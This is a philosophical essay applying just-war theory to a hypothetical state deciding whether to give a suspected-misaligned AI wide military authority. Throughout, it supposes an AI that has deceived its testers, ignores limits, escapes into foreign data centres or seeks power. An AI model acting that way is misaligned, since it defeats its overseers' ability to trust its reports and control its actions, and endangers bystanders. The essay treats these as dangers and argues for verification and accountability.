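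Waldron suggests a different reading in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*. He argues that Walzer was thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes rise so high that the ordinary restraints on fighting are no longer viable, rather than proposing to change the laws of war. If that is right, an enemy has no new rule to invoke, but it could still use the reasoning. Suppose A's AI went beyond B's command network and began to wreck B's hospitals and water supply. B's civilians would then face a disaster, and B's leaders could cite it as grounds for enlisting an AI that they trusted no more than A's engineers trust A's AI.

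Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer defines supreme emergency too narrowly by reserving it for leaders who have to kill innocent people intentionally. According to Neu, leaders are already in a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to fight in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. Wars nearly always kill bystanders, so if supreme emergencies exist at all, a country could justifiably go to war only in one. Neu takes no position on whether any war can be justified. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, also sees nothing special about the extreme case. He argues that war always involves getting one's hands dirty, and that the rules for judging when widespread rights violations are justifiable are already well understood.

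Walzer could reply that Neu erases the difference between intended and foreseen killing, on which non-combatant immunity depends. But Neu's point matters for A even if he is wrong about ordinary wars. A's lawyers might say that A does not need an exemption, since it would attack only a military target and would endanger everyone else by accident. On Neu's view, if A can foresee that its choice may destroy innocent people, it must still show them, as it would if it intended to kill them, that the danger is grave and close and that nothing else will avert it.

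### How close the danger must be

On Bellamy's reading, Walzer's imminence condition requires both a danger that is already present and leaders who have no alternative left.

A case can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. Suppose A's scientists learn that in eighteen months B will have an AI able to shut down all of A's defences, leaving A helpless from then on. The danger is eighteen months away, but A's last chance to prevent it may be now. If imminence matters only because it shows that leaders have run out of options, A's situation seems to qualify as a supreme emergency.

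Leaders who argue like this usually have more options than they admit. Eighteen months is long enough to strengthen networks, look for allies or negotiate. They would also be acting on a forecast, and forecasts about AI are too unreliable to act on in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Many people now expect it within a decade. Expert opinion can move that far in three years, so a government should be very suspicious of any claim that it has exactly eighteen months.

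A government that fears losing its lead in AI is further still from disaster. For the loss to end in massacre, the rival would have to pull ahead, turn its advantage into military dominance, decide to exterminate its neighbour and then succeed. If each of these four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 6 per cent chance. That risk of extermination is dreadful and would justify enormous effort and expense within the rules, but it is not a supreme emergency. Rivals who fear each other can always produce a figure like this, so if it were enough, they would have permission to break the rules nearly all the time.

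Waiting could be a mistake in one case, the possible "intelligence explosion" that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage over all the others. Some analysts worry that such a state could find and destroy its rivals' nuclear submarines and missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attempt. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. But if the sceptics are wrong, a threatened country might see nothing alarming until it was too late to respond. A government could reasonably call the danger imminent, but only if it had good evidence both that a hostile state had begun such a process and that the state intended extermination. The possibility that a rival's research could lead to such a process is not evidence of either.

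### Whether breaking the rules is necessary and will work

Primoratz rejects the bet that Walzer thinks a leader in Churchill's position had to make. He thinks Walzer gives full weight to the horror the enemy threatens and too little to the horror of the proposed remedy. Primoratz says leaders need very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons, they must refrain even in a desperate situation, because they would be betting the lives of innocent people.

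Few attacks on civilians would pass this test. Bellamy finds it difficult to recall any war won by killing civilians, and he thinks that killing them contributed to the defeats of the Bosnian Serbs and the Rwandan Hutus in the 1990s. Bombers attacking cities are not attacking the army that is about to invade. British bombing did so little to stop German industry that it produced more than three times as much in July 1944 as in February 1942.

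Bellamy also shows how a government can create its own necessity. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, argued between the wars for bombing the enemy's industrial and civilian centres and against close support for the army. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, proposed attacking supply lines, headquarters and communications instead. Trenchard's view prevailed. In 1940 bombing cities looked like the only choice partly because the air force had spent twenty years preparing for it. A government that put most of its defence effort into an AI it could not trust might end up in the same position. It would have no other option left, and its citizens, who may have had no say in the matter, would be in just as much danger, but its leaders could not honestly blame the enemy alone for the lack of alternatives.

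Bellamy thinks a threatened country can fight very hard without targeting civilians. In a supreme emergency he would even give up Walzer's demand that soldiers take extra risks to spare civilians. Pilots could fly higher and bomb less accurately, and almost any amount of unintended destruction would be acceptable if the military target were important enough. He admits he cannot prove fewer civilians would die this way. So even a critic who forbids every deliberate attack on civilians has no automatic objection to A's plan. Bellamy's verdict would depend on whether the harm was proportionate, counting the possible harm to the rest of the world.

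Brian Orend, another of Walzer's critics, proposes rules for a country that is already in a supreme emergency. It should act only as a last resort, announce its plans, ask for international help, act only to survive and have a reasonable chance of success. Orend presents these as rules of prudence, but Sandin doubts that they are, because a country that cared only about surviving would try anything, however unlikely to work, and might do better to keep its plans secret. Sandin thinks most of the rules make better sense as moral ones. For example, it would be wrong to expose other people to great risks to reduce one's own risk very slightly.

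The publicity rule would be especially awkward for A. If A announced its plan, B would protect its network or attack first. If A said nothing, neutral countries would have no chance to object or prepare for an AI that might get into their own systems. A could perhaps warn some of them in confidence, but one of them might tell B.

Suppose, though, that A had excellent evidence that its plan was necessary and would succeed. Statman argued in 2006 that even this would not justify the exemption, because its defenders have misunderstood what kind of permission it is. *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji 2010) sets out his argument and then replies to it. Defenders usually say that the exemption permits the lesser evil, but Statman points out that most people's intuitions do not depend only on how many innocent people die. Imagine that a large, evil country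 is about to exterminate a small, decent one, which only weapons of mass destruction can save. Most people would let the small country use them, even if this would kill more innocent people than it saved.

Statman thinks self-defence explains this better, since a person may kill ten guilty attackers to save her own life. Self-defence also explains why the exemption does not seem to cover natural disasters. The United States could not justifiably divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. But self-defence justifies killing only people who are responsible for the threat, and German children were not responsible for the threat Hitler posed. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis. In *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National Defence* (2006), he also argues that philosophers who treat such an emergency as a tragic dilemma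 offer an attractive solution that fails.

Benbaji tries to save the lesser-evil justification by changing what counts as evil. He argues that a murderer who believes his victims have no moral worth, and that killing them is good, does something worse than an ordinary murderer. Preventing these dehumanising killings might therefore justify causing a larger number of deaths that involve no such contempt. This explains the intuition about the small country quite well. It is harder to justify to the larger number of people who would die, since they lose their lives whether or not their killers feel contempt for them.

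Statman's argument is a stronger objection to A's case than to wartime Britain's. The Germans whom Britain bombed belonged to the country that posed the threat, but A's neutral neighbours do not, so even a successful self-defence argument would not permit A to harm them. They are in roughly the same position as the Libyans in the asteroid story, except that A would expose them to a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster. That difference might make a tiny risk tolerable, if A could show that it was tiny.

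### Threats with no enemy behind them

Sandin asks whether the exemption could cover a pandemic, an earthquake or an asteroid. He calls a threat antagonistic when someone brings it about with malicious intent. To test the doctrine on a threat that is not antagonistic, he imagines a group of poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a lethal new flu virus is emerging among them. The farmers do not know this, and there is no time to explain it. Unless outsiders isolate them or force risky drugs on them, some of which will kill, the virus will spread and nearly wipe out the outsiders' own community.

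A disease can destroy a community as completely as an army can, so Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine could be extended to cover disease. But he doubts that the doctrine itself is defensible and urges extreme caution in using it, particularly when there is no enemy.

A misaligned AI is hard to place on either side of this line. Sandin separates threats that people intend from those they cause by accident, whether or not they are at fault. An AI that ignores its limits to finish a task belongs with the accidents, because its developers did not intend that behaviour, though they may well be to blame for putting it to work. An AI that was trying to take power would be much more like an enemy, because it would hide its plans and respond to attempts to stop it, even if it might have no malice towards anyone. By Sandin's definition, an AI suspected of being misaligned therefore falls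 on the side without an enemy, at least until there is better evidence about its goals.

This matters most when the AI itself is the emergency. Suppose a system has escaped into data centres in a neutral country and threatens to destroy a whole people. On the stretched version of Walzer's doctrine, that people's government might claim the exemption and attack the data centres, killing civilians who worked or lived there. If the exemption is a form of self-defence, the government could not claim it, because the civilians did not create the threat and, unlike Sandin's farmers, are not carrying it.

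B is an ordinary enemy, so A does not need the stretched doctrine to claim an emergency. But the AI that A would release as a remedy is a danger more like the virus than like an army, since it could spread to people who have no part in the war. Sandin asks how leaders could ever know that they were respecting Walzer's limit, that the remedy must not cause a worse disaster. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. Sandin wonders what would have happened if they had been wrong. A's engineers have no comparable way to calculate what their AI would do with real power, and they would have to guess during an invasion.

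### Country A at war and in a race

A government that is losing a war and one that is losing a technological race may feel similar fear, and both may have an AI that promises to save them. To compare the two situations, suppose that countries A and B are at peace, but B's AI research is about to overtake A's. To stay ahead, A's leaders are considering letting an AI they suspect is misaligned run their country's research with very little supervision.

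| Test | A at war | A in a peacetime race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity | Yes, if B means to do to the whole country what it has done in the territory it holds | Only if B would use its lead to exterminate or expel A's people |
| Imminence | Yes, the danger is weeks away | No, A fears a future danger |
| Necessity | Possibly, if narrower permissions, allies and surrender on terms have all failed or offer no hope | No, A can still negotiate and improve its defences |
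| Prospect of success | Uncertain, because the AI has deceived the people who test it | Poor, because B can speed up too |
| No worse disaster | Unknown | Unknown, and probably harder to judge as the AI improves |

When A is at war, it has a strong case that the threat is imminent and, even by Primoratz's narrow test, that it is grave. Its case that using the AI would succeed is weaker than it looks. A's engineers might have test results showing that the AI could disable B's network, but they cannot simply accept the reports of a system that has already deceived its operators. The evidence that makes A doubt the AI's aims is also a reason to doubt its abilities. A would need to check the results without relying on the AI's own account, and Primoratz would want that check to be very convincing before A endangered anyone else.

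In the peacetime race, A fails the tests of imminence and necessity. Whether it meets the gravity test depends on what B would do with its lead, and being second is not a moral disaster. Enlisting the AI would also give A little assurance of winning. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win such a race. They also think the race would make war more likely and could end with nobody in control of the winning system.

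Rendall and colleagues are writing about the United States and China, where the language of emergency is already in use. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match the most competent people at most mental tasks. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues say China does not so far seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, an American government that cited a race as its emergency would be helping to start that race.

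Racing could also cause the war that A fears. Each side would find it hard to tell who was ahead, and either might strike early because it believed it was about to fall behind. If B then invaded, A's leaders could truthfully say that the danger was imminent, but their own racing would have made the war more likely.

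## Justified, excused or still wrong

Suppose that country A is at war, passes all of these tests, and its leaders give the AI the authority it needs. People would still disagree about whether the leaders had done wrong. They might have done nothing wrong, because it was the best choice open to them. They might have done wrong, but under so much pressure that nobody should blame them much for it. Or they might have done something wrong that they were right to do, which is Walzer's view and sounds like a contradiction. Which description is true determines what the leaders would owe after the war to their own citizens and to the neutral peoples whose safety they gambled with.

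### Justification and excuse

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who offers an excuse typically admits doing something wrong, while someone who offers a justification typically denies it. A driver who runs a red light because a passenger is holding a gun to her head has an excuse. An ambulance driver who runs one to reach a dying patient has a justification.

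A's leaders would prefer a justification. They would then owe the public their reasons and evidence, as for any large decision, but no apology. But a justified act can still require compensation. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone thinks the hiker was right to do it and should also pay for the furniture. Similarly, A would owe compensation to any neutral country that its AI damaged, even if the risk had been worth taking.

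An excuse would fit A's leaders badly, because a cabinet that hears its engineers' doubts, argues for two days and votes has much more of a choice than the driver with a gun to her head. The pressure might still be a reason for a lighter penalty. An excuse would also be better for everybody else in one respect, because it sets no precedent, whereas the next frightened government could cite a court's decision that A's leaders were justified.

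### The politician who orders torture

Dirty hands is the idea that a leader can be right to do something that is still wrong, and carry guilt for it. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) took the phrase from a Jean-Paul Sartre play in which a Communist leader says he has plunged his hands into filth and blood. The leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer thinks no one can.

One of his examples is a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. The other is a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war and flies to the colonial capital to negotiate during a terrorist campaign there. The authorities are holding a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within twenty-four hours. Officials ask the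 politician to authorise torture. He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order to save the people in the buildings.

Walzer thinks the politician has done the right thing and has also committed a moral crime. Unlike St Augustine's soldier, who is sad about killing in a just war but does not think he is doing wrong, the politician believes he has done wrong. He is correct, because the prisoner did not deserve torture, whatever else he deserved. His readiness to admit his guilt and bear it is the only evidence he can give that he is still a good man. If he cared only about politics, he would pretend he had done nothing wrong.

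The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* contrasts these cases with the supreme emergencies of Walzer's later work, where the danger is the devastation of a whole people or its way of life. In Walzer's 1973 account, a leader had enough reason to break the rules if a few hundred lives, or even an election, were at stake. A's leaders would meet that lower threshold on the first day of the invasion, as would most governments in most wars. Walzer later set a much higher threshold, but he still held that leaders who break the rules for good reason are guilty.

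### Whether an act can be right and wrong

Critics object that this is incoherent. If the politician ought to give the order and also ought not to give it, then it seems he ought to both give it and not give it. That is impossible, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so at least one of the two duties does not exist.

Walzer answers several utilitarian versions of this objection. Some utilitarians say that a leader should look only at his options and their likely results, and that if he does this honestly he may make a mistake but can't commit a crime. Walzer replies that nobody lives like that, because we share rules with other people and have to explain ourselves to them when we break one. Other utilitarians say that the rules only summarise past calculations, so a leader who breaks one after careful thought could be proud of it. Walzer says that in practice people rarely are proud,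 and that they defend themselves with excuses as well as justifications. He quotes Hamlet, who claims a good result but admits the cruelty when he tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought guilt was useful because people who expect to feel guilty are less likely to break good rules. Walzer points out that this works only on people who don't believe Hare's account, since a politician who accepts that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt is merely a helpful habit will probably stop feeling it.

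These replies describe how people talk and feel, and a utilitarian can say that the feelings are mistaken. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze disagrees. Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* quotes him as denying that guilt is left over from a primitive moral sense and treating it as a sign that morality itself is divided. But Walzer himself describes undeserved guilt. Armies sometimes give blanks to some members of a firing squad, so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, Walzer is glad that the trick works. So feeling guilty can't prove that the act was wrong, and we need some other reason to think so.

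An act can be the best choice open to a leader and still wrong a particular person, who had a claim against such treatment. These judgments are consistent because one is about the decision and the other is about what the leader did to that person. The prisoner still has a complaint even though his treatment saved the people in the buildings. This claim is weaker than Walzer's talk of crimes suggests, and it makes the politician rather like the hiker in the cabin, except that the politician cannot replace what he destroyed. But it is coherent, and it supports most of what Walzer wants to say about the aftermath.

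The distinction also matters if A's gamble succeeds. On Walzer's reading, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that a leader who does something terrible has to wait for the result, which will make him either justified or a criminal. Walzer objects that results have many causes, including luck, and that "history has no powers of absolution". Suppose A's AI disables B's network, gives back its authority and harms nobody else. A's neighbours would still have lived for weeks with a danger they never accepted, and A's victory would not show that the danger was small, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival does not show that she was fit to drive. A's leaders would owe those neighbours the whole truth, including the test records, even when most people in A would rather celebrate.

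### Punishment and Arthur Harris

Walzer compares three ideas of what should happen to a leader with dirty hands. Machiavelli thought that success brings a leader glory and that people forget his crimes, but he did not describe what the leader should feel. The German sociologist Max Weber imagined a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul and suffers for it. Walzer distrusts this figure because he decides his own punishment. When a minister tells the country how heavily a decision weighed on him, no one can check whether he has suffered for it. Walzer prefers the idea in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian revolutionaries kill and then accept execution.

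Walzer takes a milder lesson from Camus. People who commit civil disobedience break the law for moral reasons and accept the punishment, and leaders with dirty hands should do something similar. We would honour them for the good they did and punish them for the wrong. But they break moral rules on behalf of the state, so the state is unlikely to punish them, and Walzer can think of no other authority that could, apart from a priest.

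If he is right, A's leaders would first owe disclosure, since nobody can judge a secret. They should then face an inquiry or a trial, even if it ended in a light sentence. It seems they should at least resign, though not necessarily stay out of office for life. Walzer thinks that leaders who have served a fixed penalty for a fixed crime can have clean hands again, and he doesn't want a country to have rulers who believe their souls are already lost. But he has in mind a wrong that does limited harm. If A lost control of its AI, the harm might keep spreading long after a trial, or there might be no court left to hold one.

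In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer discusses the people who carry out such orders. Arthur Harris ran the bombing of German cities with his government's approval, and more than 55,000 of his aircrew died. After the war several other leading commanders became peers, but Harris did not, and his crews received no campaign medal of their own. Walzer thinks this refusal of honour, which he knows was hard on Harris, did a little to restore the country's commitment to the rules it had broken. He writes that a nation fighting for survival must use unscrupulous or morally ignorant soldiers and disown them when they are no longer useful. He would rather say that decent people sometimes have to do terrible things and must then find a way to reaffirm the values they overthrew, but he thinks the bleaker statement is probably more realistic.

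The history does not fit Walzer's account neatly. Harris rose to the air force's highest rank in 1946 and became a baronet in 1953, and by some accounts he turned down a peerage in protest at the treatment of his crews. The government's silence may have owed more to embarrassment than to remorse. Nobody who had made the decision offered to accept a penalty for it. Churchill, who had approved the campaign, drafted a note in March 1945 questioning the bombing of cities merely to spread terror, then withdrew it and signed a milder one.

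If A copied Britain, it would disgrace the engineers who ran the AI, some of whom had reported its deceptions. That would be perverse, because the people with the most authority should owe the most. The inquiry should therefore investigate the ministers who gave the order. Engineers who gave a warning and then obeyed would mainly owe it their testimony.

### Orend's moral tragedy

Orend agrees with Walzer that the ordinary prohibitions still fully apply in an emergency, but he does not think breaking them is right. In *The Morality of War* (2006) he says that a country in a supreme emergency has "run out of permissible options". It commits murder if it massacres enemy civilians, and it fails to protect its own civilians from murder if it refuses. He calls this a tragedy, meaning a situation in which every choice is wrong.

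Defenders of such dilemmas usually deny that "he ought to do each" implies "he ought to do both". Someone who has promised to attend two weddings on the same day ought to keep each promise, but cannot keep both, and will owe an apology to the couple whose wedding he misses.

Orend turns to prudence because he thinks morality offers no way out. In his view, a country facing destruction will fight to survive whatever philosophers say, and he offers his rules on last resort, publicity, outside help, intention and prospects of success so that it can at least do so intelligently. He insists on last resort partly because leaders may be wrong about how bad the emergency is.

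Sandin, who thinks that most of the rules are really moral ones, also rejects Orend's claim that animal instinct will drive a threatened country to fight. Only the country's citizens have instincts, and theirs may be to run away. If instinct did settle the matter, refusing would not be an option and there would be no dilemma. Sandin also points out that several of the rules help a country tell whether it is in an emergency but give it little guidance once it is. For example, if allies can still save it, it has not run out of options. He thinks that, read as moral rules, all of them except right intention amount to weighing the good and bad effects of each course, which anyone who rejected the exemption could do without them.

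These criticisms are mostly fair, since a cabinet studying test reports on a deceptive AI is not acting on instinct. But neither philosopher stresses how the rules would be useful afterwards. If A had asked for help and nobody had come, or had warned its neighbours in confidence, its leaders could prove it.

Orend's rules are meant to guide action, not to settle blame, so they do not cover what A's leaders would owe. If every option was wrong, the leaders could not tell a court that they had made the right choice, only that the alternatives were also wrong. They would owe an account and repair to the people they had endangered. If they had refused the AI's help and watched B carry out its massacres, they would also owe the survivors an account.

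### Anscombe's absolute ban

Absolutists think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so they recognise no exemption. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She was not a pacifist, and she granted that the bombs had probably prevented a bloody invasion. But she said the Allies had made an invasion look necessary by insisting on unconditional surrender when Japan wanted to negotiate.

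That is a good reply about Japan, but it doesn't help A, which did not choose its situation and has no offer of terms it can trust. In a case like that, an absolutist has to say that a people should accept its own destruction rather than murder anyone. Anscombe, a Catholic, believed that God had forbidden murder, and readers who don't share her faith may find this too much to ask.

But her ban does not cover A's plan, because A would not be choosing to kill anybody innocent. In the same pamphlet she says that an air force which attacks factories and dockyards as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people, and that this is not murder unless those responsible lacked scruple in considering the possibilities. This is probably the most useful test that absolutism offers A. If its leaders ignored the reports of deception, or left the AI with permissions they could have removed,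 they should stand trial for any deaths that followed, and the emergency would be no defence. If they had looked honestly at what the AI might do and restricted it as tightly as they could, they should still have to prove that they took this care, and help the people they had harmed.

### Coady and getting out of evil

Coady, who would rather give the exemption to nobody, proposes an alternative he calls extrication, for leaders who are already involved in something wrong and need a way out. Suppose a new government inherits an unjust war. It ought to stop fighting, but if it withdraws its troops overnight, the enemy may slaughter the people who helped them. Coady thinks the government may continue for a limited time so that it can leave with the least harm. He used the idea in a 1989 essay on nuclear deterrence, which he considered immoral but too dangerous to abandon at once.

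Extrication does not permit A to enlist its AI, because B committed the wrong that A is trying to escape, and A would be committing a new one. It would become relevant the day after A enlisted the AI. By then the AI might be running A's communications, and switching it off at once could cut off soldiers at the front. Extrication could then permit A's leaders to keep it running for a few days while they withdrew its permissions one at a time. A government elected after the war could be in the same position without having made the original choice.

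In this case the leaders would owe an exit, with a published timetable and an independent monitor to check that they kept to it. Without those, they could prolong the exit indefinitely, and the nuclear powers still have their missiles nearly forty years after Coady's essay.

### Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on artificial intelligence. A sentence about just war theory drew more attention than almost anything else in it. In paragraph 192, as reproduced by CCJR (2026), a council of Jewish-Christian study centres, Leo writes that the theory "is now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In a footnote, he recalls that the Catechism, the Catholic Church's summary of its teaching, sets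 rigorous conditions for military defence. He warns against reading them so loosely that they permit preventive attacks, or acts of war that can hardly avoid causing worse evils than they remove.

Catholics disagree about how much this changes. The moral theologian Tobias Winright says in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026) that the pope is not a pacifist and that the old criteria survive. Leo relies on last resort, proportionality and non-combatant immunity elsewhere in the letter, and abusing a rule does not abolish it. A remark the following month supports this reading. Leo told reporters that the criteria for a just war were not present in Iran, according to *There Is No Such Thing as a Holy War* (2026) in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns on the pope's side. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) treats the sentence as a step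 away from St Augustine, who founded both the theory and the pope's own tradition. In Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington says that the Church has come to see that basically no war is just, but that military force is sometimes legitimate.

McElroy and Winright would both let a country defend itself under strict conditions, and much of this dispute is over whether to call such a defense a just war. A's war against B would almost certainly meet both writers' conditions.

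Leo's demands about AI are a much bigger obstacle. The US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB) says in a summary that nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes, which must stay under responsible human control. The commentator Tom Nash goes through paragraph 199 in Catholic Answers' *What Pope Leo REALLY SAID About Just War*. Leo asks for a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, and says speed must never be the main motive for an irreversible decision in war. He also requires armies to identify and protect civilians.

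A's lawyers could say that disabling a computer network is not lethal. But the AI would have wide authority over A's military networks, and if it could reach weapons through them, only its good behaviour would keep it from using them. No one could verify a chain of responsibility that ran through a system whose conduct A's engineers can't explain. The plan also relies on haste and may be irreversible. Leo makes no exception for a country in A's position, so he would almost certainly tell A to refuse the AI's help.

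If A's leaders went ahead anyway, his conditions would bind them during the war and after it. They would need to record who authorised each permission, somewhere the AI couldn't alter it. Afterwards each leader would have to answer for a particular decision and couldn't shift responsibility to the cabinet as a whole. Leo's list of accountable people also includes those who design and train such systems, so the developers of A's AI would have to answer alongside the ministers who used it.

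## Lesser-evil justification and its threshold

Pope Leo would tell country A's leaders to refuse the AI's help. They would probably answer that their neighbours face a small chance of disaster while A's people face near-certain massacre, and that a decent government chooses the lesser evil. Philosophers have studied this kind of argument closely, mostly through stories about runaway trolleys. They disagree about how much greater the averted evil must be than the evil done to avert it, and few of the stories involve an evil that may never happen.

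### Who has lost a claim against harm

According to *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer 2022), a person has a lesser-evil justification when she can prevent harm only by acting against someone's rights, and the harm is great enough relative to the strength of those rights. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a passer-by can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman who can't get out of the way. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think she may turn it, although the workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed.

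The workman on the side track is innocent, which separates his case from self-defence. Jeff McMahan, the leading revisionist, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that a defender may kill an attacker because the attacker is liable, meaning that he is responsible for an unjust threat and has no complaint if the defender uses force to stop him. McMahan sets a low bar for responsibility. He imagines a woman who keeps her car in good repair and drives carefully, until a freak accident sends it towards a pedestrian. She is not to blame, but she chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk, so McMahan thinks she is liable if killing her is the only way to save the pedestrian. The workman has imposed no risk on anyone, so he is not liable even by this standard.

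McMahan therefore puts two limits on harm in war. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to it, and wide proportionality limits how much may be done to everyone else. A commander who harms people who aren't liable needs a lesser-evil justification. B's generals could hardly complain if A's AI disabled their network, but A's neighbours could if it damaged theirs.

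On this account, if A's AI got loose, A's leaders would be much like the driver, except that they would have been warned of the danger. A neighbour might then claim the right to bomb A's data centres in self-defence. McMahan thinks that people who act with a full justification do not become liable to attack, though philosophers disagree about whether their victims may still fight back. If A's justification failed, A could end up in a second war in which its opponent was in the right.

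A lesser-evil justification also differs from adding up consequences. Someone who cared only about numbers would kill one person to save two, and would not mind whether she did so by turning a trolley or by pushing a man in front of it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that saving five people justifies turning the trolley onto a workman but not pushing a man in front of it, because they take the right not to be killed as a means to be stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect. Pushing the man might become permissible if it saved a hundred people.

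Kamm (2024) asks whether someone may redirect an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people in it, even if he may not stop the missile by killing people in some other way. Redirecting the missile only changes whom an existing threat will hit. A's leaders would instead be creating a new threat, the AI, while B's army continued to threaten A. If creating a threat is harder to justify than redirecting one, A needs to be averting a greater evil than the person with the missile does.

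### Whether a leader must choose the lesser evil

Most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications treat them as permissions. On their view, a passer-by may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one workman, but she does nothing wrong if she doesn't. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, Frowe argues that the passer-by is ordinarily required to turn it. Frowe regards turning the trolley as a rescue, and holds that people have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would demand too much of them or violate somebody's rights. Turning the trolley demands little of the passer-by, and it overrides the workman's right without violating it, because the lesser-evil justification makes the act permissible.

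Critics have attacked every step of this argument. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, came to think that turning the trolley does violate the workman's rights. Others say that becoming a killer is too great a burden to demand of anyone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe on both points but dispute her claim that people must minimise harm whenever they can do so without violating rights or bearing too great a burden. Frowe accepts that the passer-by may do either if the reasons for and against turning are exactly equal. She can treat such cases as rare, because the slightest change would tip the balance. If saving five lives exactly balanced the workman's right, also saving another person's leg would make turning compulsory.

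Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the balance is usually rough. They imagine someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy. A slightly higher salary would settle a choice between two otherwise identical law firms, but not the choice between the two careers. They think that saving lives and respecting a right are just as hard to compare, so one more life need not settle whether to infringe the right. Purely as an illustration, they suggest that turning the trolley is forbidden if it saves one person, optional if it saves between three and eighteen, and compulsory if it saves a hundred.

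They also propose that if an act becomes permissible when it saves N lives, it becomes compulsory only when it saves more than M times N. With M set at 5, turning the trolley might be optional between 3 and 15 lives, and pushing the workman between 100 and 500. The stronger the right, the wider the range in which people may choose. Gordon-Solmon defends these options differently in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023), which challenges the duty to minimise harm even when the reasons for doing so are weightier.

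A's cabinet could apply the formula to the invented figures for its war, in which the AI's help would prevent 60 units of expected harm and losing control of the AI would do 10,000. Suppose that the trolley ratios apply, and that a risk counts as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A may then accept the help if the 60 units are at least three times the expected harm from losing control, so the chance of losing control must be no higher than 0.2 per cent. A must accept only if the 60 units are more than fifteen times that harm, so the chance must be below 0.04 per cent. Between those figures, A may accept or refuse.

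Frowe would leave almost no room between a gamble that is required and one that is forbidden. If the chance of losing control were slightly below the threshold, A would have to take the gamble, and if it were slightly above, taking it would be a serious wrong. A's engineers could not tell the cabinet which side of the threshold the chance was on. This makes Frowe's rule frightening to govern by, but it does not show that she is wrong.

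Her thesis is more plausible for governments than for passers-by. *Torture, Necessity, and Supreme Emergency* (Calo 2009) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thinks that a leader who could avert thousands of deaths only by torture would have "the moral and political duty" to authorise it. A private person might reasonably refuse to become a killer, but a minister has taken a job in which she decides on other people's behalf, and her clean conscience would do little for the people B massacred. The rough balance, however, depends on the strength of the neighbours' rights, not on the minister's conscience, and those rights are as strong against a minister as against a passer-by. So A's cabinet could still refuse without failing in its duty.

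### Where the prohibition gives way

Threshold deontology is the view that moral prohibitions hold until the harm of obeying them passes some very high level. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) explains that, on Moore's view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even though this would save more people than it harmed. If enough people are in danger, the same act becomes permissible and perhaps compulsory. Walzer's supreme emergency works in much the same way, except that the threshold is the destruction of a community rather than a number of people.

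Alexander thinks the line drawn by threshold deontologists is arbitrary. They say that nobody may torture an innocent person just because it would be useful, but they allow it when enough lives are at stake. If a thousand lives are enough, they need to explain why nine hundred are not. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes his worry as being that thresholds are "alien additions" that deontologists make in desperation to escape counterexamples. She replies that when two obligations conflict, the more stringent one prevails. The threshold is then the point at which the duty to save people becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture, so a deontologist can explain it without borrowing from another theory. This is a good explanation of why there should be a threshold, but it doesn't establish where the threshold is.

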